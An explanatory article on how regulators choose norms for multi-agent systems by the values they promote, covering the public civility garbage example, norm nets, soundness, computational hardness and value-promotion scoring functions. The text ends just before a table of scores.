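# Regulating multi-agent systems with norms: how the choice of norms decides which values agents promote

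## Agents, norms, values and the regulator

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment, and an agent is any program, robot or person that chooses its own actions. Examples include the robots in a warehouse and the trading programs on an exchange. The regulator, who may be a designer, a platform, an organisation or a public authority, sets the rules for the system. These rules are called norms, and each one obliges, permits or prohibits an action under stated conditions. Computer scientists have studied norms for artificial agents since the early 1990s, at first as a way to keep the agents from colliding or blocking one another. Depending on which norms the regulator chooses, the system may also become safer, faster or fairer, and since 2018 researchers have studied how to make that choice deliberately.

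### The public civility game

Several papers in this line of research use the same example, the public civility game, which Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar introduced in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (2020). Two agents travel to their destinations every day, and a piece of garbage lies somewhere along the way. Each agent wants only to arrive quickly and unhurt. Later work on choosing norms uses a simplified version in which an agent that comes across garbage can either kick it aside or carry it to a bin. Kicking it is quick, but the garbage may land in someone else's path or hit them. Carrying it to a bin takes time but leaves the street clean.

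If the regulator permits agents to kick garbage out of their way, agents in a hurry will do so. Everyone arrives on time and the garbage stays in the street, so the society is timely. If the regulator instead obliges agents to clean up whatever blocks them, they lose time whenever something lies in their path, but they may walk past everything else. The walkways become fairly clean and agents arrive somewhat late, so the society is partly timely and partly civil. If the regulator obliges agents to clean up all the garbage they see, the street is clean and agents are regularly late, so the society is civil.

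The agents have the same goals in all three cases, and only the norm differs. But the effect of the permission depends on those goals, because a permission leaves the decision to the agent. Tidy agents with plenty of time could have the same permission and still carry everything to the bin.

### Norms and values

Logicians call obligation, permission and prohibition the deontic operators, after deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what one must, may and must not do. An agent violates an obligation by not performing the action, and a prohibition by performing it. In the model of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, every norm has a penalty for non-compliance, but an agent cannot violate a permission, so the penalty for a permission never applies.

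The condition in a norm matters as much as the operator. The two obligations in the game both require cleaning and differ only in whether they apply when garbage lies in front of the agent or whenever the agent sees any. A norm therefore presupposes certain abilities. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, point out that a law against dumping garbage in public places assumes agents can recognise both garbage and public places. An obligation to clean up everything in sight likewise requires more cleaning from an agent with a good camera than from one with a poor camera.

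Norms in this sense include laws, social customs such as queueing, and ethical requirements. A thesis on learning agents, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), follows deontic logic in separating regulative norms, which oblige, permit or prohibit, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, "Clean up garbage that blocks you" is regulative, while a rule that a flattened cardboard box counts as garbage would be constitutive. Research on choosing norms by their values deals almost entirely with regulative norms and takes the meaning of terms like "garbage" as given.

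A value is a general standard by which people judge actions or states of the world as better or worse. The two values in the game are civility and timeliness. According to the psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose theory of ten basic human values many computer scientists have used, norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, while values apply across them. Timeliness applies to garbage, queues, deliveries and meetings. One value can therefore support many norms, and a single norm usually bears on several values. For example, obliging agents to clean promotes civility but harms timeliness.

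An action can also promote a value when no norm requires it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe civility with a single norm, which prohibits throwing garbage at another agent, and a separate measure of how praiseworthy each action is. Taking garbage to the bin is praiseworthy by that measure, although their norm does not require it. Philosophers call actions that are good to do but not wrong to omit supererogatory. A regulator who wants more of them has to decide whether to make them obligatory, which is the step from the permission to the two cleaning norms.

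Because values conflict, a regulator needs to know which of them matter more. A value system is a set of values with an order of preference, for example civility before timeliness. In Schwartz's account, people likewise order their values by importance, and the relative importance of competing values guides what they do. But human values may be less orderly than a ranking suggests. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents that run on large language models, describes value systems as elastic and dependent on context. A ranking made for one decision can work despite this, but norms that stay in force for years may still apply after the ranking behind them no longer holds.

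The other reason is that naming a value doesn't settle what it means. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, observes that AI research has usually specified values only by a label such as "fairness", although economists measure income inequality alone with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas. Two regulators who both put civility first may still disagree about whether it is civil for an agent to push garbage to the side of the road, where it blocks nobody. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave this outcome its own category, "semi-civility", in their simulations. Ranking the values therefore settles little until someone also specifies how to judge each action by each value.

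### Why a regulator acts through norms

A regulator that wants a civil society could try to have civil agents built, which is possible where one organisation makes all the agents. Developers of language models do something similar when they fine-tune a model on examples of good conduct or reward the answers that people prefer. Osman notes that researchers who study single agents look at the agent's decision-making, while those who study multi-agent systems look at the norms.

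The case for norms rests mainly on open systems, which agents with different makers can enter and leave. Shoham and Tennenholtz's example was a Stanford University project to fill a planned building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. They rejected two extreme ways to run it. A single programmer for all the robots is unrealistic, since no one person will control them all and nobody wants to reprogram everything whenever a robot arrives or leaves. If each programmer were entirely free, the robots would have to settle every near-collision as it arose, by negotiating with each other or appealing to a central supervisor, and the number of such cases could overwhelm both methods. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a convention instead, for example that every robot keeps to the right. This rules out some plans for each programmer but lets each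 count on how the other robots will behave.

Language models have made agents harder for a regulator to inspect. A classic software agent ran on beliefs, goals and plans that its programmer had written out, so a regulator with the code could read them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with agents whose behaviour derives from the training of a language model, which they call a big black box. A regulator may be unable to inspect the goals of such an agent even with its maker's full cooperation. The agent's behaviour in the shared environment, which is what norms apply to, is easier to observe.

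Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents with aligned values can still fail as a system, because they can face social dilemmas, in which each agent does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Some common rule is therefore necessary even if every agent has good values.

Norms can lead agents to promote values they do not hold. In this literature, an agent promotes a value when it acts in a way that serves that value, whatever its motive. A driver who stops at a crossing only for fear of a fine protects pedestrians just as well as one who cares about them. The agents in the public civility game care about reaching their destination and about their own safety, and in simulations they stopped hurting each other with garbage once a norm penalized this.

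This is both the strength and the limit of the approach, because an agent that lacks the value will do what the norm requires and no more. Under the narrow obligation, it walks past a heap of garbage half a metre from its path. Under the wide one, it has a reason to choose routes where it sees less garbage. A regulator should therefore want agents that hold the value as well as good norms, if it can have both.

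### Where norms come from

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar write that norms in multi-agent systems can be designed in advance, be synthesized while the system runs, or emerge among the agents. Their own work adds a fourth way, which is to select norms from a list of candidates.

Shoham and Tennenholtz design norms in advance and call the result a social law. Formally, a social law specifies for each action the condition under which agents may not take it, so it consists of prohibitions. Forbidding every action but one in some situation amounts to an obligation to take that action. Their study of robots on an n-by-n grid shows how much the choice of law matters. Under the first law they consider, every robot moves constantly along the same fixed, snaking route through all the points of the grid. The robots never collide, but a robot may have to travel almost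 the whole grid to reach the point next to it, which takes on the order of n² steps.

A better law needs robots that can perceive their immediate neighbours. It adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. The robots plan their own routes within those limits. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take a robot t steps alone takes about t + 2n steps, so a journey of n steps takes about three times as long. Both laws prevent every collision but differ in how much freedom they leave the robots.

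Finding such laws by computer is hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They add that a slow computation is acceptable because a designer needs to solve the problem only once, as long as the system's characteristics stay the same. They consider a law good if each agent can reach its own goals whatever the other agents lawfully do. This test ignores wider values, so keeping left would do as well as keeping right. With the garbage norms, the regulator has to consider values, because all three norms give the agents a workable rule but differ in the value they serve.

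Synthesising norms while the system runs suits environments that nobody can foresee in detail. A program observes the agents and adds or revises norms when their interactions go wrong. This lets the system respond to surprises but leaves less time to reason about each norm. Norms can also emerge without a regulator, when agents that meet repeatedly settle into a pattern and come to expect it of each other, as people do with queues. Researchers have also seen social norms form in simulated societies of language-model agents without anyone programming them. Norms that emerge are not necessarily good, and hurried agents left to themselves, for example, would probably settle on kicking.

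In selection, the regulator starts from a list of candidate norms and enacts the subset that best suits its purpose. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) had already studied how to choose among several workable social laws, and Serramia and colleagues made a society's values the criterion for choosing. Their approach lets the regulator see what it is choosing between, but the regulator has to supply the candidates, the relations between them, the effect of each norm on each value, and the order of preference among the values. Every candidate must also be acceptable on its own.

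The four origins overlap in practice, since a list of candidate norms may come from existing law, a designer or a synthesis program. A regulator can also judge an emergent norm by the same standards as the norms on its list, even if the regulator did not help create it.

### Three questions for the regulator

A regulator who wants to choose norms for the values they promote has to know which norms promote which values, how to turn a ranking of values into a choice of norms, and whether the agents will comply. These questions predate language models, but Zeng and colleagues show where they arise now in a survey that draws on more than 200 publications. They conclude that when many agents interact, value alignment becomes an organisational problem of shared norms and coordination, which training each model separately does not solve.

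In one of its examples of the link between norms and values, agents that manage a city's traffic might put efficiency before fairness and so deepen social inequality. This can happen even if no rule mentions fairness. A norm that gives priority to the busiest roads looks technical, and the regulator has to examine its effects to learn which neighbourhoods it favours.

Values are harder to rank when several authorities have a say. Zeng and colleagues distinguish universal values, those of a nation, culture or industry, and those of a single organisation. These levels can conflict, as when a national transparency requirement clashes with a company's wish for privacy. Serramia and colleagues describe a similar conflict within one government, where obliging a senior official to report all meetings promotes transparency but demotes security. Whether to enact that norm depends on which value the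 society ranks higher, and by how much.

Early research on social laws assumed that agents would obey the designer's law. Tennenholtz (1998) observed that this assumption weakens when each agent has a different designer, since some laws may then be irrational for an agent to follow. Among the garbage norms, for example, hurried agents will gladly use the permission to kick, but they have most reason to break the most civil of the three norms, the obligation to clean up everything in sight.

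Agents that run on language models can face this decision without a programmer first translating the norm into logic. A regulator can thus address them in ordinary language, though Bădică and colleagues warn that it is ambiguous in ways that formal languages were meant to prevent. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), an agent capable of handling norms should identify the relevant ones, detect violations, and weigh the consequences when deciding whether to follow a norm. Such an agent may therefore decide not to comply.

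Zeng and colleagues therefore call for incentive-compatible rules, under which compliance is the agent's own best option. Such rules are needed most where agents from different developers communicate and work together through open standards such as the Agent-to-Agent protocol. In these settings, one agent's departure from the common values can spread to others and become hard to trace. The survey leaves open whether regulators should continue to supervise individual systems or start supervising the whole ecosystem of agents that such protocols connect.

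## Candidate norms and the sets that can stand together

To choose among norms, a regulator has to write them all in the same form, so that a program can compare them, and work out which can be in force together. Both tasks come before considering values, and mistakes in them carry over into the final choice.

### How to write a norm down

In many papers on norm selection and synthesis, a norm is a pair ⟨φ, θ(a)⟩, where φ is a precondition, a is the action the norm regulates, and θ is one of three deontic operators: obligation (Obl), permission (Per) or prohibition (Prh). The norm applies to an agent whenever the agent's own view of its surroundings satisfies φ, so the agent needs to check only what it can perceive.

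In this notation, the three candidate norms of the public civility game are:

- Per(kg) = ⟨{garbage in front}, Per(kick)⟩, the permission to kick.
- Obl(cg) = ⟨{garbage in front}, Obl(clean)⟩, the narrow obligation to clean.
- Obl(ca) = ⟨{sees garbage}, Obl(clean)⟩, the wide obligation to clean.

Some versions also state who has to comply. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) replaces the precondition with an addressee, as in Obl(locals, fill in form) for a rule at an airport border. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses both a precondition and a role, and arranges the roles in a hierarchy so that a norm for all travellers covers both locals and foreigners. The garbage norms need no addressee because they apply to every agent in the street.

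Instead of setting norms about actions, a regulator could list the states it wants to avoid, such as a street full of garbage, and leave agents to find their own ways of avoiding them. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, give two reasons against this. Each agent would have to work out how to avoid the unwanted states, which can be hard. And when several agents could prevent the same problem, they would have to agree on which of them does it, and they may not have time. Under Obl(cg), by contrast, the agent whose path the garbage blocks knows that it is the one who has to deal with it.

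### Where the candidates come from

Candidate norms can be written by people or proposed by programs. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, norms are often unavailable in an explicit, structured form until the people who need them write them by hand. One family of programs that propose norms includes IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis machine), which Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues presented in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* in 2013.

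IRON monitors a system from outside while it runs. Its designer specifies what counts as a conflict, for example a collision between cars, and provides a grammar of the situations and actions from which IRON can build norms. Whenever a conflict occurs, IRON compares the situation just before it with the situation after and creates a norm meant to prevent it. It then scores each norm on effectiveness, which is high if agents that follow the norm rarely end up in a conflict, and necessity, which is high if agents that break it often do. When all the specific norms that fall under a more general one score well, IRON replaces them with the general norm. If the general norm later performs badly, IRON brings back the specific ones and switches off those that do not work.

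Morales and colleagues tested this on a simulated junction of two roads, where cars ignored the norms in 30% of their decisions. In all 100 simulations, IRON found a stable set of norms that prevented collisions when cars complied. In a typical run, it tried 16 norms and ended with four, including one that requires a car to stop when another approaches from its left. Cars took about 27 time steps on average to reach their destinations, compared with 46 under traffic lights and an expected 19 without any stops. IRON still found stable norms in every run when cars broke them half the time, but it found none when the violation rate exceeded 80%. Some violations help IRON, because a norm that nobody breaks provides no evidence of what would happen without it.

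The designer's definition of a conflict limits which values the candidate norms can serve, before anyone has ranked the values. In the garbage example, if only injuries count as conflicts, IRON may search for norms about when to kick and have no basis for proposing cleaning. If garbage left in the street counts too, IRON may propose an obligation to clean, but it will not detect that agents arrive late.

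Other programs look for norms that correctly classify records of past behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that both finding such a norm and revising an existing one to classify the records correctly are NP-complete, like the design of social laws.

Language models can now draft fluent rules in plain language, but these may be impossible to enforce. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, give the example of a restaurant attendance policy that relies on tracking systems or staff testimony when the restaurant has neither on record. Their method builds each rule from five parts: scope, trigger, norm, evidence and procedure. It searches for a combination that the available records support before writing the text. In their main test, this raised the average quality score, as graded by GPT-5.1,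 from 68.8% to 81.0%.

The pair ⟨φ, θ(a)⟩ does not include evidence or procedure, so a candidate norm can be well formed and still unenforceable. Obl(ca) may have this weakness, because the regulator would need to know what garbage an agent saw to tell whether it had broken the norm.

### Relations between norms

*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) defines three relations between candidate norms. Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible. For example, Per(kg) is exclusive with both obligations to clean, Obl(cg) and Obl(ca). Exclusivity is symmetric but not transitive, since an agent can comply with both of these obligations at once.

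Two norms are substitutable if they serve the same purpose. For instance, border officials can monitor who enters by registering passports or by having travellers fill in a form with the same details. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues treat this relation as transitive, so if one norm can replace a second and the second can replace a third, the first can also replace the third.

Finally, one norm generalises another if it covers everything the other covers and more. Obl(ca) generalises Obl(cg), because an agent with garbage in front of it also sees that garbage.

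A norm net ⟨N, R⟩ consists of the set N of candidate norms and the set R of the three relations between them. Any two norms can stand in at most one of these relations. Any subset of N is a norm system. A norm system is conflict-free if no two of its norms are exclusive, and non-redundant if no two are substitutable and none generalises another, directly or through intermediate norms. It is sound if it is both conflict-free and non-redundant.

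The three garbage norms form seven non-empty norm systems, and only the three with a single norm are sound. Per(kg) conflicts with each obligation, and the two obligations together are redundant. A single norm is always sound, so a regulator with at least one candidate can choose a sound system.

Redundant norms do less damage than conflicting ones. An agent that cleans up everything it sees already complies with Obl(cg), so enacting both obligations would not change its behaviour. But each agent would have more norms to check, and a regulator that adds up scores norm by norm would count the same benefit twice.

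Redundancy can also arise among specific norms. If a general norm covers two groups and each group has its own specific norm, enacting both specific norms amounts to enacting the general one. The optimisation programs of 2017 and 2018 therefore forbid choosing all the specific norms directly under a general norm. The drawback is that when a general norm has only one specific norm under it, the program can never choose the specific one. For example, Obl(cg), the compromise between civility and timeliness, is the only norm under Obl(ca), so the rule would exclude it. The 2020 definition of soundness by Serramia and colleagues avoids this by applying the rule only where a general norm has at least two specific norms under it.

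### The airport border

The 2017 and 2018 papers both illustrate soundness with five candidate norms for an airport border:

- n1: all passengers may cross the border.
- n2: all passengers must register their passports.
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form.
- n4: locals must fill in a form.
- n5: visitors must fill in a form.

In the papers, n1 is exclusive with n2 and with n3, because officials cannot let passengers simply walk through and also demand something of them. The norms n2 and n3 are substitutable, and n3 generalises both n4 and n5.

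Serramia and colleagues name {n1, n4} as a possible sound norm system. It lets everyone cross without any further action but requires locals to fill in a form. For locals, these norms contradict each other just as n1 and n3 do. The set counts as sound only because nobody declared n1 exclusive with n4. In the example of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, {n1, n4} is one of the four best answers when the regulator wants as many norms as possible. The definition of soundness in both papers would also admit {n1, n4, n5}, which lets everyone cross freely and makes everyone fill in the form. The program cannot return that set, though, because of the rule against choosing all the specific norms.

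The 2020 version of the example has seven norms and adds the missing relations. Serramia and colleagues declare free crossing exclusive with each of the other six norms, including the forms for locals and for foreigners, so the only sound system that contains free crossing is now free crossing alone. The largest sound systems have three norms: an obligation to show either an identity card or a passport, a security check, and one of the three norms about forms.

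Letting specific norms inherit exclusivity from the general norm above them would not have filled the gap reliably. Under this rule, n1 would exclude n4 because it excludes n3. That result is correct, since n1 applies to everyone. But a permission for only visitors to cross freely would conflict with n3, which makes everyone fill in a form, and with n5, which makes visitors do so. The rule would then wrongly treat n4 as incompatible with this permission, even though n4 concerns only locals.

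Soundness thus depends on the relations that the regulator declares. If the regulator overlooks a conflict, the program will treat a contradictory set as sound and may recommend it. In the civility game, for example, the regulator could then permit agents to kick a piece of garbage and also oblige them to clean it up. Such an oversight is easy to avoid with three norms, which form only three pairs. But n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the seven border norms form 21.

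### Finding relations by computer

The selection papers take the relations between norms as given, and in 2018 Serramia and colleagues left discovering them automatically to future work. Programs can already find some relations from the wording of the norms. IRON treats one norm as more general than another if both have the same operator and action and the specific norm's precondition logically implies the general norm's. This test would work for the two cleaning norms if someone added the fact that agents see whatever lies in front of them.

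Conflicts between norms are hard to find because they may appear only in particular circumstances. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes two rules for a robot that assists people at home. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, and the other forbids the call if the emergency level is low. An existing tool translates such rules into a formal language, then uses a model checker to search the possible sequences of events for one in which the robot cannot comply with both.

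The output is hard to read for the lawyers and ethicists who write the rules, so Kleijwegt and colleagues added a language model that explains each conflict and suggests repairs. In their user study, two groups each worked first on a set of four rules with the model, then on another set without it. They fixed all four rules within the 25-minute limit with the model, but only two without it. The study is too small to show how large the benefit is, and tiredness may have affected the second task.

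Even a perfect checker can find only the conflicts written into the rules. In the border example, the phrase "without any additional action" appears in the explanation but not in the formula Per(all, cross border). Taken literally, the formula is compatible with every obligation on the list, since a traveller may be allowed to cross and still have to fill in a form. The conflict arises only if the regulator means the permission to include that phrase.

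Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, does not count a similar pair of norms as a conflict. In that example, an employee must go to work every weekday but may take a day off after requesting it. Joyce treats the permission as overriding the obligation whenever it applies. On that reading, free crossing for locals would be an exemption from the form, and the regulator could enact both norms.

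Declaring two norms exclusive is also a blunt way to deal with a conflict, since the regulator then has to give up one of them entirely. Legal systems often keep both and decide which takes precedence. A newer norm may prevail over an older one, a higher authority's norm over a lower authority's, or a more specific norm over a more general one. Joyce illustrates precedence by specificity with an example from the philosopher Horty, in which one norm forbids eating with one's fingers and another requires it for asparagus. Both can remain in force if the specific norm prevails when asparagus is served. The norm net has no precedence relation, so a regulator that wants this result must write the exception into the general norm's precondition.

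A program can also learn how norms relate by observing what happens when agents follow or break them. *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) does this with LION, a successor to IRON. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, where one must give way to the left and the other to the right. If they collide only when both break their norms, one of the norms is enough, and LION records the two as substitutable. In 96% of simulations, LION produced sets of norms with on average 90% fewer substitutable pairs than the previous method did, so the cars had fewer restrictions to observe.

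A norm net cannot fully represent the relations that LION learns. In LION's model, substitutability is not transitive, because two norms may each be able to replace a third without being able to replace one another. The norm net treats all three as interchangeable, so it would exclude one of those two norms. LION also identifies complementary norms, which prevent collisions only if agents follow both. The norm net has constraints that stop the regulator from enacting two norms together, but none that require one norm to come with another.

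### As many norms as the budget allows

The simplest version of the selection problem ignores values. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that every candidate is acceptable, so the regulator wants to enact as many as it can. They give each norm n a representation power r(n), which measures how much of the candidate list it stands for. The only condition on r is that a general norm has at least as much representation power as the norms it generalises. The regulator looks for the sound norm system with the largest total representation power.

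The result depends on how the regulator measures representation. If each of the five border norms counts as 1, four systems tie with a total of 2: {n1, n4}, {n1, n5}, {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also propose inclusion power, by which a norm counts for itself and for every norm it generalises. The general form-filling norm n3 then counts as 3 and is the best choice on its own. Under their other measure, generalisation power, a norm at the top of a hierarchy counts as 1, and the norms directly under it share that amount equally. n4 and n5 then count as half each, and the same four systems tie again.

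Norms also cost something to introduce and enforce, and the costs may include political or social ones if the regulator can put a number on them. Each norm has a cost c(n), and the total may not exceed a budget b. To combine the two aims, the program maximises

(w_r / R_max) · Σ r(n_i) · x_i + w_c · (y − (1/b) · Σ c(n_i) · x_i).

The variable x_i is 1 if the regulator enacts norm n_i and 0 if not. The weights w_r and w_c, which add up to 1, set the importance of representation and of low cost. Dividing representation by R_max, the total representation power of all norms that no other norm generalises, puts it on the same scale as cost. The variable y is 1 if the system contains any norm and 0 if not, so an empty system scores 0. For every pair of norms that is exclusive, substitutable or related by generalisation, the program adds the constraint x_i + x_j ≤ 1, which allows at most one of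 the two.

In the border example, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues give free crossing a cost of 0, the form for everyone a cost of 5 and every other norm a cost of 2. With inclusion power, equal weights and a budget of 5, the best choice is free crossing alone, with a score of 0.6. They then raise the cost of free crossing to 6, because unchecked passports could cause political problems with neighbouring countries. If the budget also rises to 10, the best choice becomes the form for everyone, with a score of 0.55.

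The budget affects this result because it limits the total cost and because the program divides each cost by it. With a budget of 5, the form for everyone would use the whole budget and score only 0.3, less than a single cheaper obligation at 0.4. With a budget of 10, it would use half and score 0.55. A regulator that receives more money may therefore impose a more demanding norm even though its costs and priorities have not changed.

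Most regulators already have norms in force. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest adding these to the norm net, with their relations to the candidates. The regulator can then either keep them all, which makes them fixed constraints on the choice, or let the program replace them. If Per(kg) were already in force and had to stay, the regulator could not add either cleaning norm.

If every norm counts as 1, the three garbage norms tie on representation power. On inclusion power, Obl(ca) scores 2 and the others score 1, so before accounting for costs, the regulator would impose the heaviest obligation merely because it covers the most situations. To choose on better grounds, the regulator needs a score for how each norm affects civility and timeliness. In 2018, Serramia and colleagues added such scores to the objective as a third term with its own weight.

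### How hard the choice is to compute

Finding the best sound norm system is NP-hard even without costs or values, so it is at least as hard as designing social laws. The proof uses the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to find the largest group of points in which no two are joined.

Any such graph can be turned into a norm net in which each point is a norm with a representation power of 1 and each line is an exclusivity relation. The net has no other relations, so its sound norm systems are exactly the independent sets, and the system with the most representation power is the largest of them. A fast method for every norm selection problem would therefore solve every independent set problem quickly. In the version with costs, each norm costs 1 and the budget equals the number of norms, so every set of norms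 fits within the budget.

Joyce uses the same correspondence to find conflict-free norms, drawing the norms as a graph and colouring it so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Norms of the same colour then do not conflict with each other. Finding a colouring with the fewest colours is itself NP-hard, so Joyce uses faster methods that may use more colours than necessary.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst cases, and typical cases may be much easier. To test this, Serramia and colleagues generated 27,000 random problems without values and solved them on an ordinary desktop computer. The norm nets had about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, and the problems also varied in the shape of the generalisation hierarchies, the number of exclusivity relations and the budget. The hardest cases took an average of 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000.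 Going from 1,000 to 5,000 norms increased the average time 40-fold, but it stayed under five minutes.

Problems with many generalisation relations were easier to solve, because once the solver selects the norm at the top of a hierarchy, it can discard every norm below it. Exclusivity relations made problems harder. In these experiments they connected only the top norms, and when one excluded another, the solver had to examine the specific norms underneath. The hardest problems had no generalisation relations at all. The experiments do not fully separate the two effects, because nets with fewer generalisation relations also received more exclusivity relations. Serramia and colleagues therefore analysed the ratio of generalisation to exclusivity relations, and found that solving times rose steeply as it approached zero. A larger budget made the problems only slightly harder.

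Adding values only slightly changed solving times. Serramia and colleagues tested this on nets without generalisation relations, with about one value for every 33 norms. With 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 seconds without values to 227 seconds when they linked norms to values at random. With 1,000 norms it rose from 6.3 to 6.8 seconds, and with 500 it stayed at 1.7 seconds. When 80% of the 5,000 norms supported the less preferred values, the median fell to 191 seconds, because the solver could discard low-scoring norms early. Problems became harder when many norms had similar scores.

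These tests covered only norms that fully support values, but a real norm often supports one value and harms another, as the cleaning norms do. Such norms may have similar total scores, which would make it harder to choose between them, but the experiments did not measure this.

Serramia and colleagues suggest using their method for public consultations such as those on the French website Parlement et Citoyens, which had collected 1,411 proposals by November 2017. Judging by the experiments, a solver could choose among that many norms in a few minutes at most. But someone would first have to declare how the proposals relate to each other, and 1,411 proposals form nearly a million pairs.

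## Scoring how far a norm promotes a value

The simplest way to link norms to values is to list the values each candidate norm supports, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues did in 2017. In their model, every norm supports at least one value and none harms any, so adding a norm always raises the system's value score. A regulator in the public civility game could record that an obligation to clean supports civility, but could not record that it makes agents late.

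In 2018, Serramia and colleagues replaced the list with numbers. The regulator gives each norm a support rate for each value, from -1 (the norm totally demotes the value) to 1 (the norm totally promotes it), with 0 for no effect. For example, a norm that requires dark clothes at a funeral has a positive rate for respect. At the airport border, free crossing has a rate of 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, while each of the four obligations has a rate of -1 for free movement and 1 for safety.

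Directly stated rates are easy to understand, but Serramia and colleagues write in *Value-aligned AI* that such numbers are difficult to find and can bias the choice of norms. Mistakes are also easy to miss. In the paper's example, an obligation to show a passport supports free movement, while a permission to cross the border supports safety. The two values seem to be swapped, and a program would accept them either way.

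The 2018 border example has a similar problem. For a society that prefers free movement to safety, the paper gives two best answers, each combining free crossing with a form for one group of travellers. By the stated rates, however, the form does exactly as much harm as free crossing does good, so free crossing alone should score higher. The paper's answers are correct only if one counts the values each norm supports and ignores those it harms.

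### Judging actions before norms

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes how to derive the scores instead of asking for them. The regulator judges actions, and a formula turns these judgements into a score for any norm about those actions. The formula is based on an idea from ethics. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip. A permission promotes the value if the action is good to perform, and a prohibition does if the action is bad to perform and good to skip.

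In this model, an action includes the conditions under which an agent performs it, so the narrow and wide cleaning norms regulate different actions, cg and ca. In *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) explains why the conditions matter using smoking, which is worse for public health in a hospital than at home.

Each value consists of two judgement functions. For an action a, α⁺(a) says how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻(a) says how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both are numbers from -1 to 1, where a negative number means that the choice is blameworthy and 0 means that it is neutral. They must also satisfy

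α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0,

so they can never both be positive or both be negative. If it were civil to clean and equally civil not to clean, civility would give the regulator no reason to prefer either. The condition applies to each value separately, so civility and timeliness can still disagree about the same action.

The regulator judges skipping an action separately from performing it because some actions, called supererogatory, are good to perform but not bad to skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern debate about them to the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who in 1958 gave the example of a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others. Repaying a debt, by contrast, is good to do and bad to skip. A single number for each action could not express this difference.

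### From judgements to a score

A promotion function π takes a value and a norm and returns a number from -1 to 1, which is positive if the norm promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. Serramia and colleagues require five properties of any such function:

- **Dependence on operator and judgement only.** The score depends only on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits, and on the two judgements of the action. If cleaning up garbage and turning down loud music have the same civility judgements, obligations to do either have the same civility score.
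- **Deontic coherence.** For the same action, an obligation and a permission cannot have opposite signs, and a prohibition cannot have the same sign as either. If permitting agents to kick garbage harms civility, prohibiting it cannot harm civility too.
- **Neutrality.** If performing and skipping an action are both neutral, every norm about it scores 0. If civility has nothing to do with which shoes an agent wears, a norm about shoes has a civility score of 0.
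- **Praiseworthiness pursuit.** If an action is good to perform, obliging or permitting it cannot score below 0, and prohibiting it cannot score above 0. Since cleaning is civil, a ban on cleaning cannot promote civility.
- **Blameworthiness avoidance.** If an action is bad to perform, obliging or permitting it cannot score above 0, prohibiting it cannot score below 0, and obliging it cannot score higher than permitting it. Forcing agents to kick garbage is at least as uncivil as letting them.

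These properties restrict the sign of a score but say little about its size. Even a function that gave every norm a score of 0 would satisfy all five. The regulator therefore has to choose a particular function, and Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

- Obligation: π = (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- Prohibition: π = −(α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- Permission: π = ε · (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2

The regulator chooses ε, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation. Dividing by 2 keeps the score between -1 and 1. An obligation scores 1 only if performing the action is as praiseworthy as possible and skipping it is as blameworthy as possible.

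Serramia Amoros proves that this function has the required properties. The proof relies on the rule that the two judgements never have the same sign, so subtracting α⁻ never reverses the sign of α⁺. Without that rule, an action could be judged 0.2 for performing it and 0.9 for skipping it. Obliging agents to perform it would then score -0.35, even though the action is praiseworthy.

### The scores of the garbage norms

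In the example of Serramia and colleagues, cleaning up garbage in the way is highly civil to perform but neutral to skip, because the garbage doesn't belong to the agent. Performing it is slightly bad for timeliness and skipping it is slightly good. The judgements for cleaning up everything in sight are more extreme because that covers more garbage. Kicking gets the worst possible judgement for civility and the best for timeliness. With ε set to 1, the scores are:

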